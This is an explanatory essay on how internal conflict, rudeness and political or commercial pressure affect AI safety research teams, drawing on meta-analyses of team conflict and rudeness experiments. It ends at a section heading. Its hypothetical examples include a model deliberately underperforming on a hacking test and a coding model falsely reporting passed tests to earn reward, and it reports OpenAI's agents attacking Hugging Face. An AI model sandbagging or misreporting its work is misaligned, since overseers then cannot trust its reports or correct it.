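# How conflict and political pressure affect AI safety research teams

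## What do safety research teams depend on, and what conflicts and pressures affect them?

An AI safety research team is a group inside an AI developer that studies the risks of the company's models or ways to reduce them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all employ people to do this work. These researchers examine the products of the company that pays their salaries, owns the computers they use and decides what to do about their results. A quarrel with colleagues, or pressure from a government official or a chief executive, can therefore affect what a team studies and what its members are willing to say.

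Some safety researchers test whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Others work on alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intended. Still others study monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. For example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well people can look inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. Safety researchers supply much of the evidence for deciding whether to hold a model back. Other staff do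 more operational work. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described platform safety teams that set rules for users, watch how models behave after release and pass what they learn back to the safety teams upstream.

### What a team needs from its employer

To do its work, a safety team depends on its company for computing power, access to unreleased models, permission to publish, and a chance to be heard before the company decides on a release.

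Safety research teams depend on computing power, or compute, which means time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. A single safety experiment may require training a model several times with small changes, or running it through thousands of test tasks. Companies also use these chips to serve paying customers and train the next model. In the economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), any extra chip for safety research has to come from customers or from research that makes models more capable. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Gan's model assumes, without measurements from any company, that 5 per cent of compute initially goes to safety, 50 per cent to capability research and 45 per cent to customers.

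Companies' own figures on safety computing are hard to interpret. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review in September 2026 that the company had shifted between 5 and 10 per cent of its computing from training towards safety (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had estimated that its new safety monitoring added about 20 per cent to its compute needs (Constantin, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, 2026). Monitoring a running model is a safety expense, but it doesn't give researchers chips for experiments. A company can therefore spend much more on safety without shortening its research team's wait for computing. Someone also has to check that companies deliver the computing they promise. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent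 AI, the field of its Superalignment team.

Access to unreleased models matters because a company can act on a danger most easily before customers have the product. In June 2026, Anthropic's researchers were automating much of their work with Mythos, a model the public could not use. Outsiders could use a weaker model, Fable, but Anthropic had built in safeguards to stop them from using it for frontier AI development, as Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* described. A researcher who resigns loses access to the company's internal models and can no longer repeat or extend experiments on the newest systems. Some of the work also needs models that are still in training. OpenAI, for example, tests monitorability both during training and before deployment.

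Researchers' careers depend on publication, which also lets other developers and academics check a result and build on it. An employer can legitimately hold a paper back to protect trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, but it can also use that power to suppress an embarrassing finding. Amodei addressed this risk in September 2026 when he proposed giving outside evaluators desks, badges and company computers at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), those evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings merely because they were unfavourable. These terms were for outside evaluators, while Anthropic's own researchers still publish as employees.

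A safety team has a hearing when the people who decide on a release see its evidence in time to act on it. At OpenAI, that evidence goes through the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the group recommends safeguards but has no veto. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. When OpenAI introduced the arrangement in 2023, the chief executive appointed the group's members for one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. By November 2026, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before it could move to customers.

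An episode at Anthropic shows that a safety team can delay a release when leadership listens to its concerns. In February 2025, members of the team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was close to release, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered further tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the delay painful. This account comes from Bloomberg, via Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025).

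In each case the managers who grant what the team needs are also responsible for products. A New York Times report carried by The Irish Times in September 2026 said that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were urging executives to slow down while both companies planned stock-market listings, worried about antitrust law and watched Chinese competitors. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so its managers now also answer to public shareholders. But commercial interest does not always conflict with caution. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

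Dependence of this kind is common across the industry. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on the fairness, privacy, transparency or safety of AI products. More than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies often gave this work lower priority than other AI development. Most of these people have different jobs from researchers who test the most advanced models, so the review is useful background but does not show how any particular safety team fares.

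### Conflict inside the team and pressure from outside it

*The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (de Wit, Greer and Jehn, 2012) defines conflict within a group as a process that arises when members perceive incompatibilities or differences among themselves. Management researchers usually divide it into types, which they expected to have different effects. An argument about the work might bring out information the team needed, while hostility would probably distract everyone.

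*Task conflict* is disagreement about the content of the work, such as what a result means or what to do next. Suppose a model gives partial instructions for growing a dangerous virus. One evaluator considers this a serious warning, but her colleague replies that a biology student could find the same information in a library.

*Relationship conflict* is personal friction, dislike or hostility between people who work together. If the colleague mocks the evaluator as a doomsayer in the team's chat channel and she stops inviting him to meetings, they have a relationship conflict, regardless of what the model can do.

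*Process conflict* is disagreement about who does what and who gets which resources. The same two people might want the same block of chips in the week before a launch, or each might think the other should write the safety report.

*The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, by Yuan, Yin and Sun, traces this scheme largely to the work of Karen Jehn and her colleagues in the 1990s and adds status conflict, a struggle over rank within the team. The boundaries between the types have changed over time, which complicates comparisons between older and newer studies. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) gave the distribution of resources as an example of task conflict, so a dispute over chips would be task conflict in their scheme but process conflict under the definition above. Real disputes also mix the types. A researcher who fails to get compute may conclude that the manager doubts the risk, dislikes the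 researcher or simply has too few chips, and each explanation calls for a different remedy.

Political pressure is an attempt by officials, or by company leaders with political or public-relations aims, to change what a team studies, finds or says. In an everyday case, a government-affairs manager asks the team to soften a paragraph about cyberattacks because the chief executive is meeting ministers that week. This differs from two colleagues arguing about politics, which De Dreu and Weingart would class as relationship conflict. A launch date chosen to beat a competitor is commercial pressure, although the same executive may have both political and commercial motives.

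Officials sometimes apply such pressure in public. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed, judging that Clark and Amodei were sincere. Sacks was attacking a company leader's public argument, not a research team's findings, so the episode shows pressure on Anthropic's message but not whether any research changed. Company leaders can also limit what employees may influence. When OpenAI staff raised concerns about contracts with the Pentagon, chief executive Sam Altman mentioned recent military operations and told them, "You don't get to weigh in on that." The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* took the remark from a New Yorker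 profile. The remark was about military policy, so it is less direct evidence of pressure on safety research than a refusal to discuss a safety test would be.

### Effort, candour and output

Conflict and pressure could harm a safety team in at least three ways: its members may do less, say less or produce less.

Effort is the work and resources that go into safety research. Hours worked, departures and computing use are all imperfect measures of it. Departures can make effort look lower than it is, because people leave for better pay as well as out of frustration. Staff numbers can make it look higher. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by late 2026 Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety projects and was moving more than 100 others. Those projects included security and safeguards as well as alignment, so the transfer greatly increased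 safety effort but did not put 100 more people into research.

Candour is saying what one believes about a risk, to colleagues, managers, outside evaluators or the public. The natural measure is the number of concerns people raise compared with the number they withhold, but withheld concerns leave no record, so researchers have to ask about them in interviews or anonymous surveys. A rise in complaints may mean that the dangers have grown or that people have become less afraid to mention them. Candour also depends on the audience. The researcher Jacob Coxon and his colleagues at Anthropic had been candid with each other before any of them was candid in public. When he resigned in September 2026 and publicly accused the AI companies of gambling with people's lives, one colleague wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying."

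Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can admit errors and disagree without punishment. It makes candour easier but isn't the same as candour, since a determined person may speak up in a team that punishes dissent, and someone in a tolerant team may stay quiet because a colleague has already made the point.

A safety team's output includes papers, evaluations and changed decisions. Papers are the easiest to count but perhaps the least informative, because a company can keep good work private. A changed decision is closer to the team's purpose. The delay to Claude 3.7 Sonnet counts as one because the team's warning led Anthropic to check before releasing the model, even though the tests found less danger than the team had feared.

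### Why cause is hard to establish

Much of what the public knows about these teams comes from people who have left them, such as Coxon and David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. Robinson announced his resignation in an essay in October 2026, and Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him as joining "a parade of former colleagues". People who resign in protest are likely to be more critical than those who stay, but they are also freer to talk, so an outsider cannot tell how far their complaints represent the team. Some current employees have also spoken publicly. After Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, Julie Steele of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind all voiced alarm under their own names, but about the danger of AI or the speed of its development, not about how their managers treat safety staff.

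Reporters fill some of the gap with anonymous sources. The New York Times relied on a dozen employees at several companies for its account of the reaction to Coxon, and it did not name most of them. Anonymity protects people who could lose their jobs, but it means readers cannot judge whether a source saw an event or heard about it, or whether the source has a grievance. Companies keep personnel matters private, so after a dismissal, such as that of three safety researchers at OpenAI in October 2026, outsiders depend on what the two sides choose to disclose.

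Even with complete records, it would be hard to tell how a dispute affected a safety team without a similar team in a similar company that had no such dispute. There are only a few frontier developers, and much happens to them at once. In the summer and autumn of 2026 OpenAI dealt with the consequences of its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face, paused some training and prepared for a stock-market listing. Any of these could have changed how many researchers left or how many papers they finished. Failed experiments may also lead a team to quarrel, so poor results can be a cause of a dispute as well as an effect. The wider literature on AI companies does not solve this problem. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments.

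In 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, review internal data and interview staff. METR used that access to estimate how fast the company was improving its models, and found that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outside evaluators could, in principle, use similar access to study how safety teams fare during a dispute.

The evidence for claims about these companies therefore varies in strength. A *reported fact* is an event that documents or credible witnesses establish, such as Robinson's departure from OpenAI. A *participant's account* is what someone involved believes happened, and why. Examples include Robinson's view that OpenAI fixes safety problems only after they emerge, which Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises, and Altman's explanation that safety researchers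 left because his "vibes" did not fit with traditional AI safety. Chen's figure of 5 to 10 per cent is also a participant's account, because it rests on an executive's word. A *measured effect* is a difference that researchers find by comparing cases, such as teams with more and less conflict, while allowing for other causes. The studies that Yuan and colleagues combine compare many work teams and come closer to this standard than any single story from an AI company, though a correlation between conflict and poor performance does not establish which came first.

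## Does disagreement within a team help or harm its work?

Early management theorists mostly saw conflict as a hindrance because it creates tension and distracts people from the task. In the 1990s Karen Jehn, the management researcher who distinguished task, relationship and process conflict, argued that the effect depends on what people are arguing about. Her 1994 study, *Enhancing Effectiveness*, compared 88 work groups that did similar jobs. Groups had more conflict when their members held different values, and also when the group's values differed from its managers'. A safety team that answers to product executives could have the second problem even if its members all agree.

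Jehn's better-known study followed in 1995 and covered 105 work groups and management teams. Members of groups with more task or relationship conflict tended to be less satisfied and less keen to stay. Task conflict harmed the work of groups with very routine jobs, but it did no harm in groups with nonroutine jobs and sometimes helped. The reasoning is that a routine job already has a good procedure, so arguing about it wastes time, while a job with no standard solution benefits from close scrutiny. If so, a safety team has more to gain from arguing about what a strange result means than from arguing about a test it runs on every new model.

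Management textbooks soon taught that task conflict was useful and relationship conflict was not. *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* (De Dreu and Weingart, 2003) questioned whether the evidence supported this, because some studies had linked task conflict to better performance, some to worse and some to neither. The paper reported a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies. Later meta-analyses included many more studies, and each changed the conclusion about task conflict.

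### What the meta-analyses found

The meta-analyses report correlations between conflict and performance, which measure how closely the two go together on a scale from −1 to 1. A negative correlation means that teams with more conflict tended to perform worse, and zero means that the two had no consistent relation.

De Dreu and Weingart found 30 suitable studies from 1994 to 2001. The average correlation with performance was −0.23 for task conflict and −0.22 for relationship conflict, so arguing about the work looked just as harmful as personal hostility. They reasoned that a little conflict makes people think harder, but more of it overloads them.

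In 2012, De Wit and colleagues analyzed 116 studies of 8,880 groups. Relationship and process conflict were still associated with worse performance, but the correlation for task conflict was now −0.01, or practically zero. When they reran the analysis using only studies that existed in 2003, they got the same general pattern as De Dreu and Weingart, so the change came from the newer studies and not simply from how the two groups of researchers classified their material. De Wit and colleagues pointed to the wider range of teams in the newer research. Only five of the earlier studies concerned decision-making teams, compared with 23 by 2012.

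Yuan and colleagues searched the literature up to January 2023 and found 268 separate samples of teams in 251 papers. In their results task conflict is harmful again on average, but only slightly, at −0.09. The table sets the three meta-analyses side by side, with the number of samples and then the number of teams in brackets. (A few of the studies in the first column measured individuals instead of whole teams.)

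| Type of conflict | De Dreu and Weingart's studies, to 2001 | De Wit and colleagues' studies, to 2010 | Yuan and colleagues' studies, to January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | −0.23 (25; 1,726) | −0.01 (95; 7,201) | −0.09 (211; 17,667) |
| Relationship | −0.22 (24; 1,808) | −0.16 (80; 5,369) | −0.28 (204; 17,792) |
| Process | no estimate | −0.15 (24; 1,752) | −0.33 (40; 3,136) |
| Status | no estimate | no estimate | −0.38 (15; 1,264) |

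The figures in the last column are more negative partly because of the larger body of evidence, which is the explanation Yuan and colleagues give, and partly because of a statistical correction. Questionnaires measure conflict imperfectly, and random measurement error makes a correlation look weaker than it is. To compensate, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. For relationship conflict, the observed average was −0.20. With typical reliabilities of 0.62 for conflict and 0.88 for performance, the corrected figure is −0.20 ÷ √(0.62 × 0.88), or about −0.27, close to the −0.28 in the table.

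De Wit and colleagues calculated reliability from how well the items on a questionnaire agreed. Yuan and colleagues used a stricter measure based on how well teammates' answers agreed, and it produces a larger correction. When they repeated the analysis with the older measure in their *Online Appendix*, they got −0.07 for task conflict, −0.23 for relationship conflict and −0.26 for process conflict. So a little under half of the apparent growth in the harm from relationship conflict, from −0.16 to −0.28, comes from the correction, and the rest comes from the studies themselves.

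### What a correlation of −0.2 means

The uncorrected figure of −0.20 for relationship conflict is easier to judge as a share of teams. Suppose 200 teams are divided into the 100 with the most relationship conflict and the 100 with the least. If conflict and performance were unrelated, 50 teams in each group would perform better than the median team.

For a correlation *r*, the share of high-conflict teams that perform above the median is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. When *r* = −0.2, this is ½ + arcsin(−0.2)/π ≈ 0.44, so about 44 of the 100 high-conflict teams perform above the median, compared with about 56 of the 100 low-conflict teams. A popular shortcut adds or subtracts half the correlation and gives 40 and 60 instead. It exaggerates the gap when conflict and performance are matters of degree, because it assumes each has only two possible values.

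The calculation assumes that conflict and performance each follow a bell-shaped distribution, that the relationship between them is linear, and that teams are split at the median of each. It compares groups of teams, so it doesn't show that reducing conflict within a team would change that team's performance.

Yuan and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between task conflict and performance varies widely, ranging from −0.48 to 0.30 in the middle 80 per cent of settings. By the same formula, about 34 per cent of the more argumentative teams would perform above the median at the low end of that range, and about 60 per cent at the high end. The average of −0.09 is therefore a poor guide to any particular team, and it is more useful to know what distinguishes the settings where argument hurts from those where it doesn't.

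### When arguing about the work does no harm

The best-supported condition for disagreement to do less harm is that arguments about the work (task conflict) stay separate from personal hostility (relationship conflict). De Dreu and Weingart divided the studies they reviewed by how closely the two types of conflict went together. The correlation between task conflict and performance was −0.10 where that link was weak and −0.35 where it was strong. Both later meta-analyses found the same pattern. In Yuan and colleagues' data, the predicted correlation between task conflict and performance is 0.07 when the two types of conflict are unrelated, −0.13 when the correlation between them is 0.5, and −0.29 when it is 0.9.

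The starting value of 0.07 is too small to distinguish from zero. This suggests that keeping personal friction out of an argument makes it harmless, but not that it makes it useful. De Wit and colleagues found a small positive effect of task conflict, 0.15, in a model that held relationship and process conflict constant. But the effect was only just statistically significant, and results varied so much across the underlying studies that they advised caution. They also warned that these are comparisons between studies. Studies in which task and relationship conflict go together may differ from others in many ways, so the pattern may not hold between individual teams.

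The results also depend on how researchers measure performance. De Wit and colleagues found that task conflict was more favourably related to performance when studies measured decision quality or financial results than when they used an overall rating. Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern, with averages of 0.19 for decision quality, 0.12 for financial performance and −0.21 for a team's general effectiveness in meeting its goals. Decision quality is probably the most relevant measure for a safety team, whose central job is to judge evidence correctly. But the average for decision quality comes from only eight samples, with 528 teams in total, and its plausible range runs from −0.29 to 0.67, which makes it too uncertain to base a policy on.

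The evidence is contradictory on Jehn's idea that nonroutine work benefits more from argument. De Dreu and Weingart found the reverse. Task conflict made no difference in production teams, which do the most routine work (a correlation of 0.04), and went with worse results in teams that made decisions (−0.20) or carried out projects (−0.26). They took this to mean that complex work suffers more because it needs people's full attention and arguing takes some of it away. De Wit and colleagues found no reliable difference between kinds of task after allowing for other factors. Yuan and colleagues, with more than 200 samples, found a pattern closer to Jehn's view, with a predicted correlation of −0.34 for production and service work but only about −0.05 for decision-making. Their data set deserves the most weight because it is the newest and largest, but even there arguing about a decision is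 roughly neutral on average.

Yuan and colleagues found no reliable advantage for top management teams in how task conflict relates to performance. An earlier analysis by De Wit and colleagues, with just over a third as many samples, had found a correlation of 0.09 in top management teams, compared with −0.21 in teams lower down. They suggested that senior managers might be more politically skilled, but also noted that task and relationship conflict were less closely linked in senior teams, which could explain the whole difference. A company should not assume that its leaders can argue without the harm that arguments cause in other teams.

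Disagreement may harm how people feel about their team even when it doesn't harm the team's performance. De Wit and colleagues found that task conflict had a correlation of −0.45 with trust, −0.31 with commitment and −0.24 with satisfaction. For relationship conflict the figures were −0.53, −0.47 and −0.54, and process conflict was at least as bad on all three. Some of this may be an artefact, since the same unhappy person often answers the questions about both conflict and trust. But process conflict deserves more attention than it usually gets in discussions of safety teams, because they depend on other people for chips and model access, which gives them many possible sources of conflict.

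### How an argument about work becomes personal

Task and relationship conflict usually occur together. De Dreu and Weingart found an average correlation of 0.54 between them, as did De Wit and colleagues. Researchers have proposed several steps by which task conflict turns into relationship conflict, and a hypothetical case shows how these steps fit together.

Suppose an evaluator reports that a new model deliberately did badly on a test of its hacking skills. A colleague replies that her test software is probably faulty. This task conflict is useful because he may be right.

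The disagreement starts to do harm if she takes the reply as a judgement on her competence. De Wit and colleagues explain this through self-verification theory, which holds that people want others to see them as they see themselves. She spent three months building the test and considers herself a careful engineer, so she could take doubts about the software as doubts about her ability.

She then goes over the exchange again and again, which takes up attention she needs for the problem itself. An experiment by Carnevale and Probst, which De Dreu and Weingart describe, supports this step. People who expected a cooperative negotiation thought more flexibly and solved problems more creatively than people who expected no conflict at all. When they expected a hostile one, their flexibility and creativity dropped sharply. The participants only had to anticipate hostility for this to happen. (Experiments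 on rudeness test what happens when people actually meet it.)

Next she looks for a motive. Perhaps he wants the launch to go ahead, or has never respected her work. Yuan and colleagues use the term misattribution for mistaking a harmless disagreement about the task for a personal attack. She answers sharply and copies in their manager. This gives him a real reason to think she is hostile, so the relationship conflict she imagined now exists.

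After that, the two of them stop showing each other early drafts, and nobody checks the software. The team now has a feud and has lost the benefit of the original disagreement. The harm may also grow. In an exploratory analysis of studies that measured conflict more than once, Yuan and colleagues found that the link between relationship conflict and poor performance grew stronger over time.

Process conflict can become personal too, and more directly, because a decision about who does what implies something about people's worth. If a manager gives one researcher the new model to study and asks another to tidy up old test results, the second may feel insulted before anyone has criticized them.

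Simons and Peterson (2000) studied what keeps task conflict from turning into relationship conflict. In the 11 studies they reviewed, the two had an average correlation of 0.47. De Dreu and Weingart report that Simons and Peterson found the two closely related in teams with little trust, but only weakly related in teams with a lot of trust. This fits the idea that the decisive step is mistaking a disagreement about the work for a personal attack. An evaluator who trusts her colleague can take a question about software at face value and check the software.

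Trust limits the damage, but De Dreu and Weingart suspected that teams benefit from task conflict only when they have high levels of trust, openness and psychological safety. In their data, task conflict was slightly harmful even when relationship conflict did not accompany it. Bradley and colleagues (2012) found that task conflict went with better performance in teams with high psychological safety. This is encouraging for AI safety teams, but success may also make people feel safe, so the finding doesn't show how much psychological safety contributed to performance.

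Encouraging people to argue openly may not be enough. In Jehn's 1995 study, groups whose norms favoured discussing conflict openly had more frequent and more intense relationship conflicts and were no better at handling them. One explanation is that such norms lead people to voice objections but don't change how colleagues receive them, which is what psychological safety concerns.

### How well the findings apply to safety research

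The meta-analyses group teams by broad kinds of work, such as production, projects and decisions. None has a category for research into the dangers of a company's own products, so applying their results to AI safety teams means extrapolating.

The first difficulty is that poor performance may cause conflict. De Dreu and Weingart acknowledged this about the studies they combined, all of which measured conflict as it occurred rather than creating it. In Yuan and colleagues' data, the predicted correlation between task conflict and performance is −0.17 in studies that measured both at the same time, but only −0.03 in studies that measured performance later. If arguments caused most of the damage, one would expect later performance to suffer too. The contrast faded once the researchers allowed for other differences between studies, so it is only a reason to doubt that arguments cause most of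 the damage.

Experiments avoid this problem, and they tend to show more benefit from disagreement. In one that De Dreu and Weingart cite, teams made better decisions when their members began with different preferences than when they began in agreement. But these experiments create a difference of opinion, whereas the questionnaires measure whether people noticed conflict. Two safety researchers could hold opposite views on a test result, settle the matter in an hour and report no conflict at all. The meta-analyses may therefore over-represent disagreements that went badly enough for people to remember them.

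The wording of the questions supports this reading. Most studies use Jehn's questionnaire, which has questions about disagreements and conflict over the work, while a newer one has questions about debates and discussions. The predicted correlation between task conflict and performance is −0.12 in studies that use Jehn's questions and 0.17 in those that use the newer ones. This difference also disappeared in the analysis that accounted for other factors, but it suggests that the long dispute over task conflict may be partly about what the term covers.

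Self-report creates a further bias. Yuan and colleagues included only studies in which team members described the conflict, and in some the same people also rated their team's performance. Someone who has had a bad month with colleagues will probably rate both badly. When team members rated their own performance, the predicted correlation with relationship conflict was −0.41. When the rating came from another source, it was still clearly negative, at −0.24. The correlation for arguments about the work weakened from −0.26 to −0.08, so the evidence of harm is stronger for personal hostility.

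Many of the teams were also unlike a safety team. Of the 95 samples on task conflict and performance that De Wit and colleagues used, 35 came from laboratories or classrooms. Students on a course project seldom have to work together again, and they don't own shares in the company whose product they are assessing. Yuan and colleagues found only a slight and uncertain difference between student teams and others, so this may matter less than it seems. A bigger difference is that members of these teams mostly wanted the same thing, such as a good grade or a successful product. In an AI company, one side in an argument about a dangerous capability may have to delay a launch if the other side is right.

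The most serious weakness is in the measures of performance. Grades, profits and managers' ratings reflect how a team does on most days. A safety team's worst failure would be a rare one, such as clearing a model that turns out to help someone build a weapon. A team could have excellent ratings for years before making that mistake.

Studies of team conflict could miss a real and important benefit from disagreement because their samples are too small. Suppose open disagreement halves the chance of missing a serious danger, from 2 in 100 assessments to 1 in 100. This would be a very large benefit for a company releasing powerful models. But to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need about 2,300 assessments by teams that disagree openly and another 2,300 by teams that don't. The average sample in Yuan and colleagues' analysis of task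 conflict contains 84 teams.

Ordinary performance measures may count a benefit of disagreement as a harm. A manager who rated Anthropic's safety team on speed would have marked it down for the extra tests that delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on how often such warnings are right and how bad the consequences would be if nobody gave them. No study of team conflict has measured either.

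## What does hostility between colleagues do to effort and judgement?

Experiments on rudeness can show whether hostility itself makes people work worse, because researchers randomly assign people to meet someone rude or someone polite. Porath and Erez define rudeness in *Does Rudeness Really Matter?* (2007) as insensitive or disrespectful behaviour that shows a lack of regard for others. Most experimenters limit it to a remark or two, so they test much less hostility than a feud between colleagues would involve.

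### Rude remarks and individual performance

Porath and Erez ran three experiments with students on management courses. Each participant had ten minutes to unscramble ten anagrams, then five minutes to list uses for a brick, a standard test of creative thinking.

In the first experiment, an actor arrived late and the experimenter sent him away. For roughly half the participants, the experimenter then complained in a low voice that students at this university were always late and unprofessional. In the second, participants missed a small sign on a door and walked in on a woman posing as a professor. She either gave them directions politely or asked "Can't you read?" and scolded them before giving directions. In the third, participants only imagined one of these scenes, or a neutral version, and wrote a short story about what they had imagined.

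| Source of the rudeness | Participants | Anagrams solved (neutral; rude) | Uses for a brick (neutral; rude) | Gap in anagrams, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter insults students in general | 98 | 5.0; 3.8 | 11.8; 8.5 | 0.6 |
| Stranger insults the participant | 82 | 5.2; 3.2 | 11.0; 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Participant imagines an insult | 94 | 6.0; 4.5 | 10.5; 8.4 | 0.7 |

The last column is calculated from the averages and spreads in the paper. A standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary from person to person, and psychologists conventionally call a gap of 0.5 standard deviations medium and one of 0.8 large.

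The insults also made people less helpful. While explaining the brick task in the first experiment, the experimenter knocked over a jar of pencils. About 90 per cent of the neutral group helped pick them up, compared with 36 per cent of those who had heard the insult. In the second experiment he dropped some books, and the figures were 73 and 24 per cent, even though he had not offended anyone. The paper describes the neutral groups as nine times more likely to help, but that is an odds ratio. Their rates of helping were between two and a half and three times as high.

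### Rudeness in a simulated emergency

Riskin, Erez and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance*, tested people doing their own jobs. They recruited 72 staff from neonatal intensive care units at four Israeli hospitals and formed 24 teams, each with one doctor and two nurses. The teams treated a mannequin representing a premature baby whose condition was rapidly worsening.

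A visiting American expert was supposedly watching the teams by webcam, but his voice was a recording. Before the exercise, he told 13 of the teams that he was "not impressed with the quality of medicine in Israel". After ten minutes, he added that staff like those he had seen wouldn't last a week in his department. The other 11 teams heard neutral remarks.

Three judges who did not know which teams had heard the insults scored the recordings from 1 (failed) to 5 (excellent). For diagnosis, the insulted staff averaged 2.65 and the others 3.18. For procedures such as resuscitation, the insulted staff averaged 2.77 and the others 3.26. Both gaps are about 0.7 standard deviations.

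Rudeness alone explained 10 per cent of the variation in diagnostic performance and 11 per cent in procedural performance, which is a lot for two remarks by a stranger. The paper's discussion attributes 52 per cent of the variation in diagnostic performance to rudeness, but that figure comes from a statistical model that also includes how well team members shared information and asked for help.

### How an insult could damage an investigation

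Researchers have proposed several ways that rudeness does this damage. Suppose a safety team is trying to find out why a coding model reported that its software had passed tests the model had never run. At the first meeting, a senior researcher tells a colleague that anyone competent would have caught the problem months ago.

One explanation is that an insult takes attention away from the task, because people replay what happened, look for excuses for the offender and consider how to respond. In their third experiment, Porath and Erez had participants memorise 15 pairs of words before imagining the scene. The neutral group later recalled 13.1 pairs on average and the rude group 11.0. Differences in recall statistically accounted for much of the gap between the groups in solving anagrams and thinking of uses for a brick. Neither bad mood nor a wish for revenge explained the gaps in the earlier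 experiments. However, participants took the recall test after the other tasks, so poor recall may be another effect of the disruption rather than its cause. In the imagined team, the insulted researcher might still be thinking about the meeting as she reads forty of the model's transcripts, and miss the three in which it wrote that it would skip the tests.

Rudeness may also stop people from sharing information and asking for help. In the study by Riskin and colleagues, judges gave the insulted teams lower marks for both. Teams that shared information better also diagnosed better, and teams that were more willing to ask for help performed procedures better. The link with diagnosis is plausible because a diagnosis depends on combining what several people have noticed. But the judges rated each behaviour with a single question and scored performance from the same recordings, so a visibly struggling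 team could have lost marks on everything.

Across five studies in *Rudeness and Team Performance*, Gale, Erez and colleagues (2024) found that rudeness makes people care less about others' interests relative to their own, which reduces information sharing and harms the team's work. Rudeness from a co-worker affected this balance about as much as rudeness from a customer or a leader. The medical study used the same scenario and the same split of 13 and 11 teams as Riskin's trial, so it is probably a further analysis of that trial rather than independent confirmation.

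In the team investigating the coding model, an engineer may know that the test server was down on the night in question but decide it isn't worth the trouble to mention. A new recruit who doesn't understand an error message may guess at its meaning instead of asking a colleague who has just humiliated someone. The team then lacks two facts it needs, even though neither person has lied or refused to work.

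People can also withdraw voluntary effort, as the students did when they left the pencils on the floor. Georgetown University's McDonough School of Business describes a poll of more than 800 workers and managers in which nearly half said that incivility had led them to cut the time and effort they put into work. The poll is weaker evidence than the experiments because it relies on people's own explanations of their behaviour. In a safety team, voluntary effort includes rereading a colleague's code, repeating her experiment and writing notes for the next investigator. A manager who checks only whether people have finished their assigned tasks could easily miss that they have stopped doing these things.

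Bystanders also put in less effort. Porath and Erez's *Overlooked but not untouched* (2009) reports three studies in which people who witnessed rudeness became less helpful. Their work also suffered, but less so when they were competing with the victim for scarce resources. A researcher who wants the insulted colleague's share of the computing budget might therefore be less disturbed by the insult than other witnesses, and a poor judge of how much harm it did. Bad mood helped explain the effect on witnesses but had not explained the effect on victims in the 2007 experiments, so the psychological mechanism is still unsettled.

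The last mechanism affects judgement more than effort. Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. In *Trapped by a First Hypothesis*, Cooper, Giordano and colleagues (2022) found in four studies that rudeness strengthens anchoring, in tasks that included medical diagnosis, general judgement and negotiation. They argue that rudeness puts people in an agitated, unpleasant state that narrows their perspective.

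Terp's *diagnosis rude*, an article from the University of Maryland, describes one of these studies. Half of a group of trainee anaesthetists watched a senior doctor scold a colleague. The whole group then examined a simulated patient who was supposedly reacting to penicillin but was in fact bleeding internally after a botched operation. Those who had seen the scolding were less able to recognise clear signs of the bleeding.

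Some of Riskin's results fit this account. The insulted staff were almost as good as the others at suspecting an infection (3.06 against 3.13). The largest gap on any item (2.15 against 3.18) was in recognising a later complication, fluid from a leaking line pressing on the baby's heart. To spot it, the team had to move on from its first diagnosis. But the gap was also wide for recognising shock, an early problem, so the pattern is only suggestive.

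The team with the coding model might decide on the first day that a logging fault caused the false reports. A week later someone finds the same false reports on machines where the logs work, and the others treat this as a second fault. They never test whether the model has learned that claiming success earns the same reward as achieving it. This could be the most serious of the four failures for a safety team, because the comforting explanation also lets a product launch go ahead.

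### How rudeness spreads

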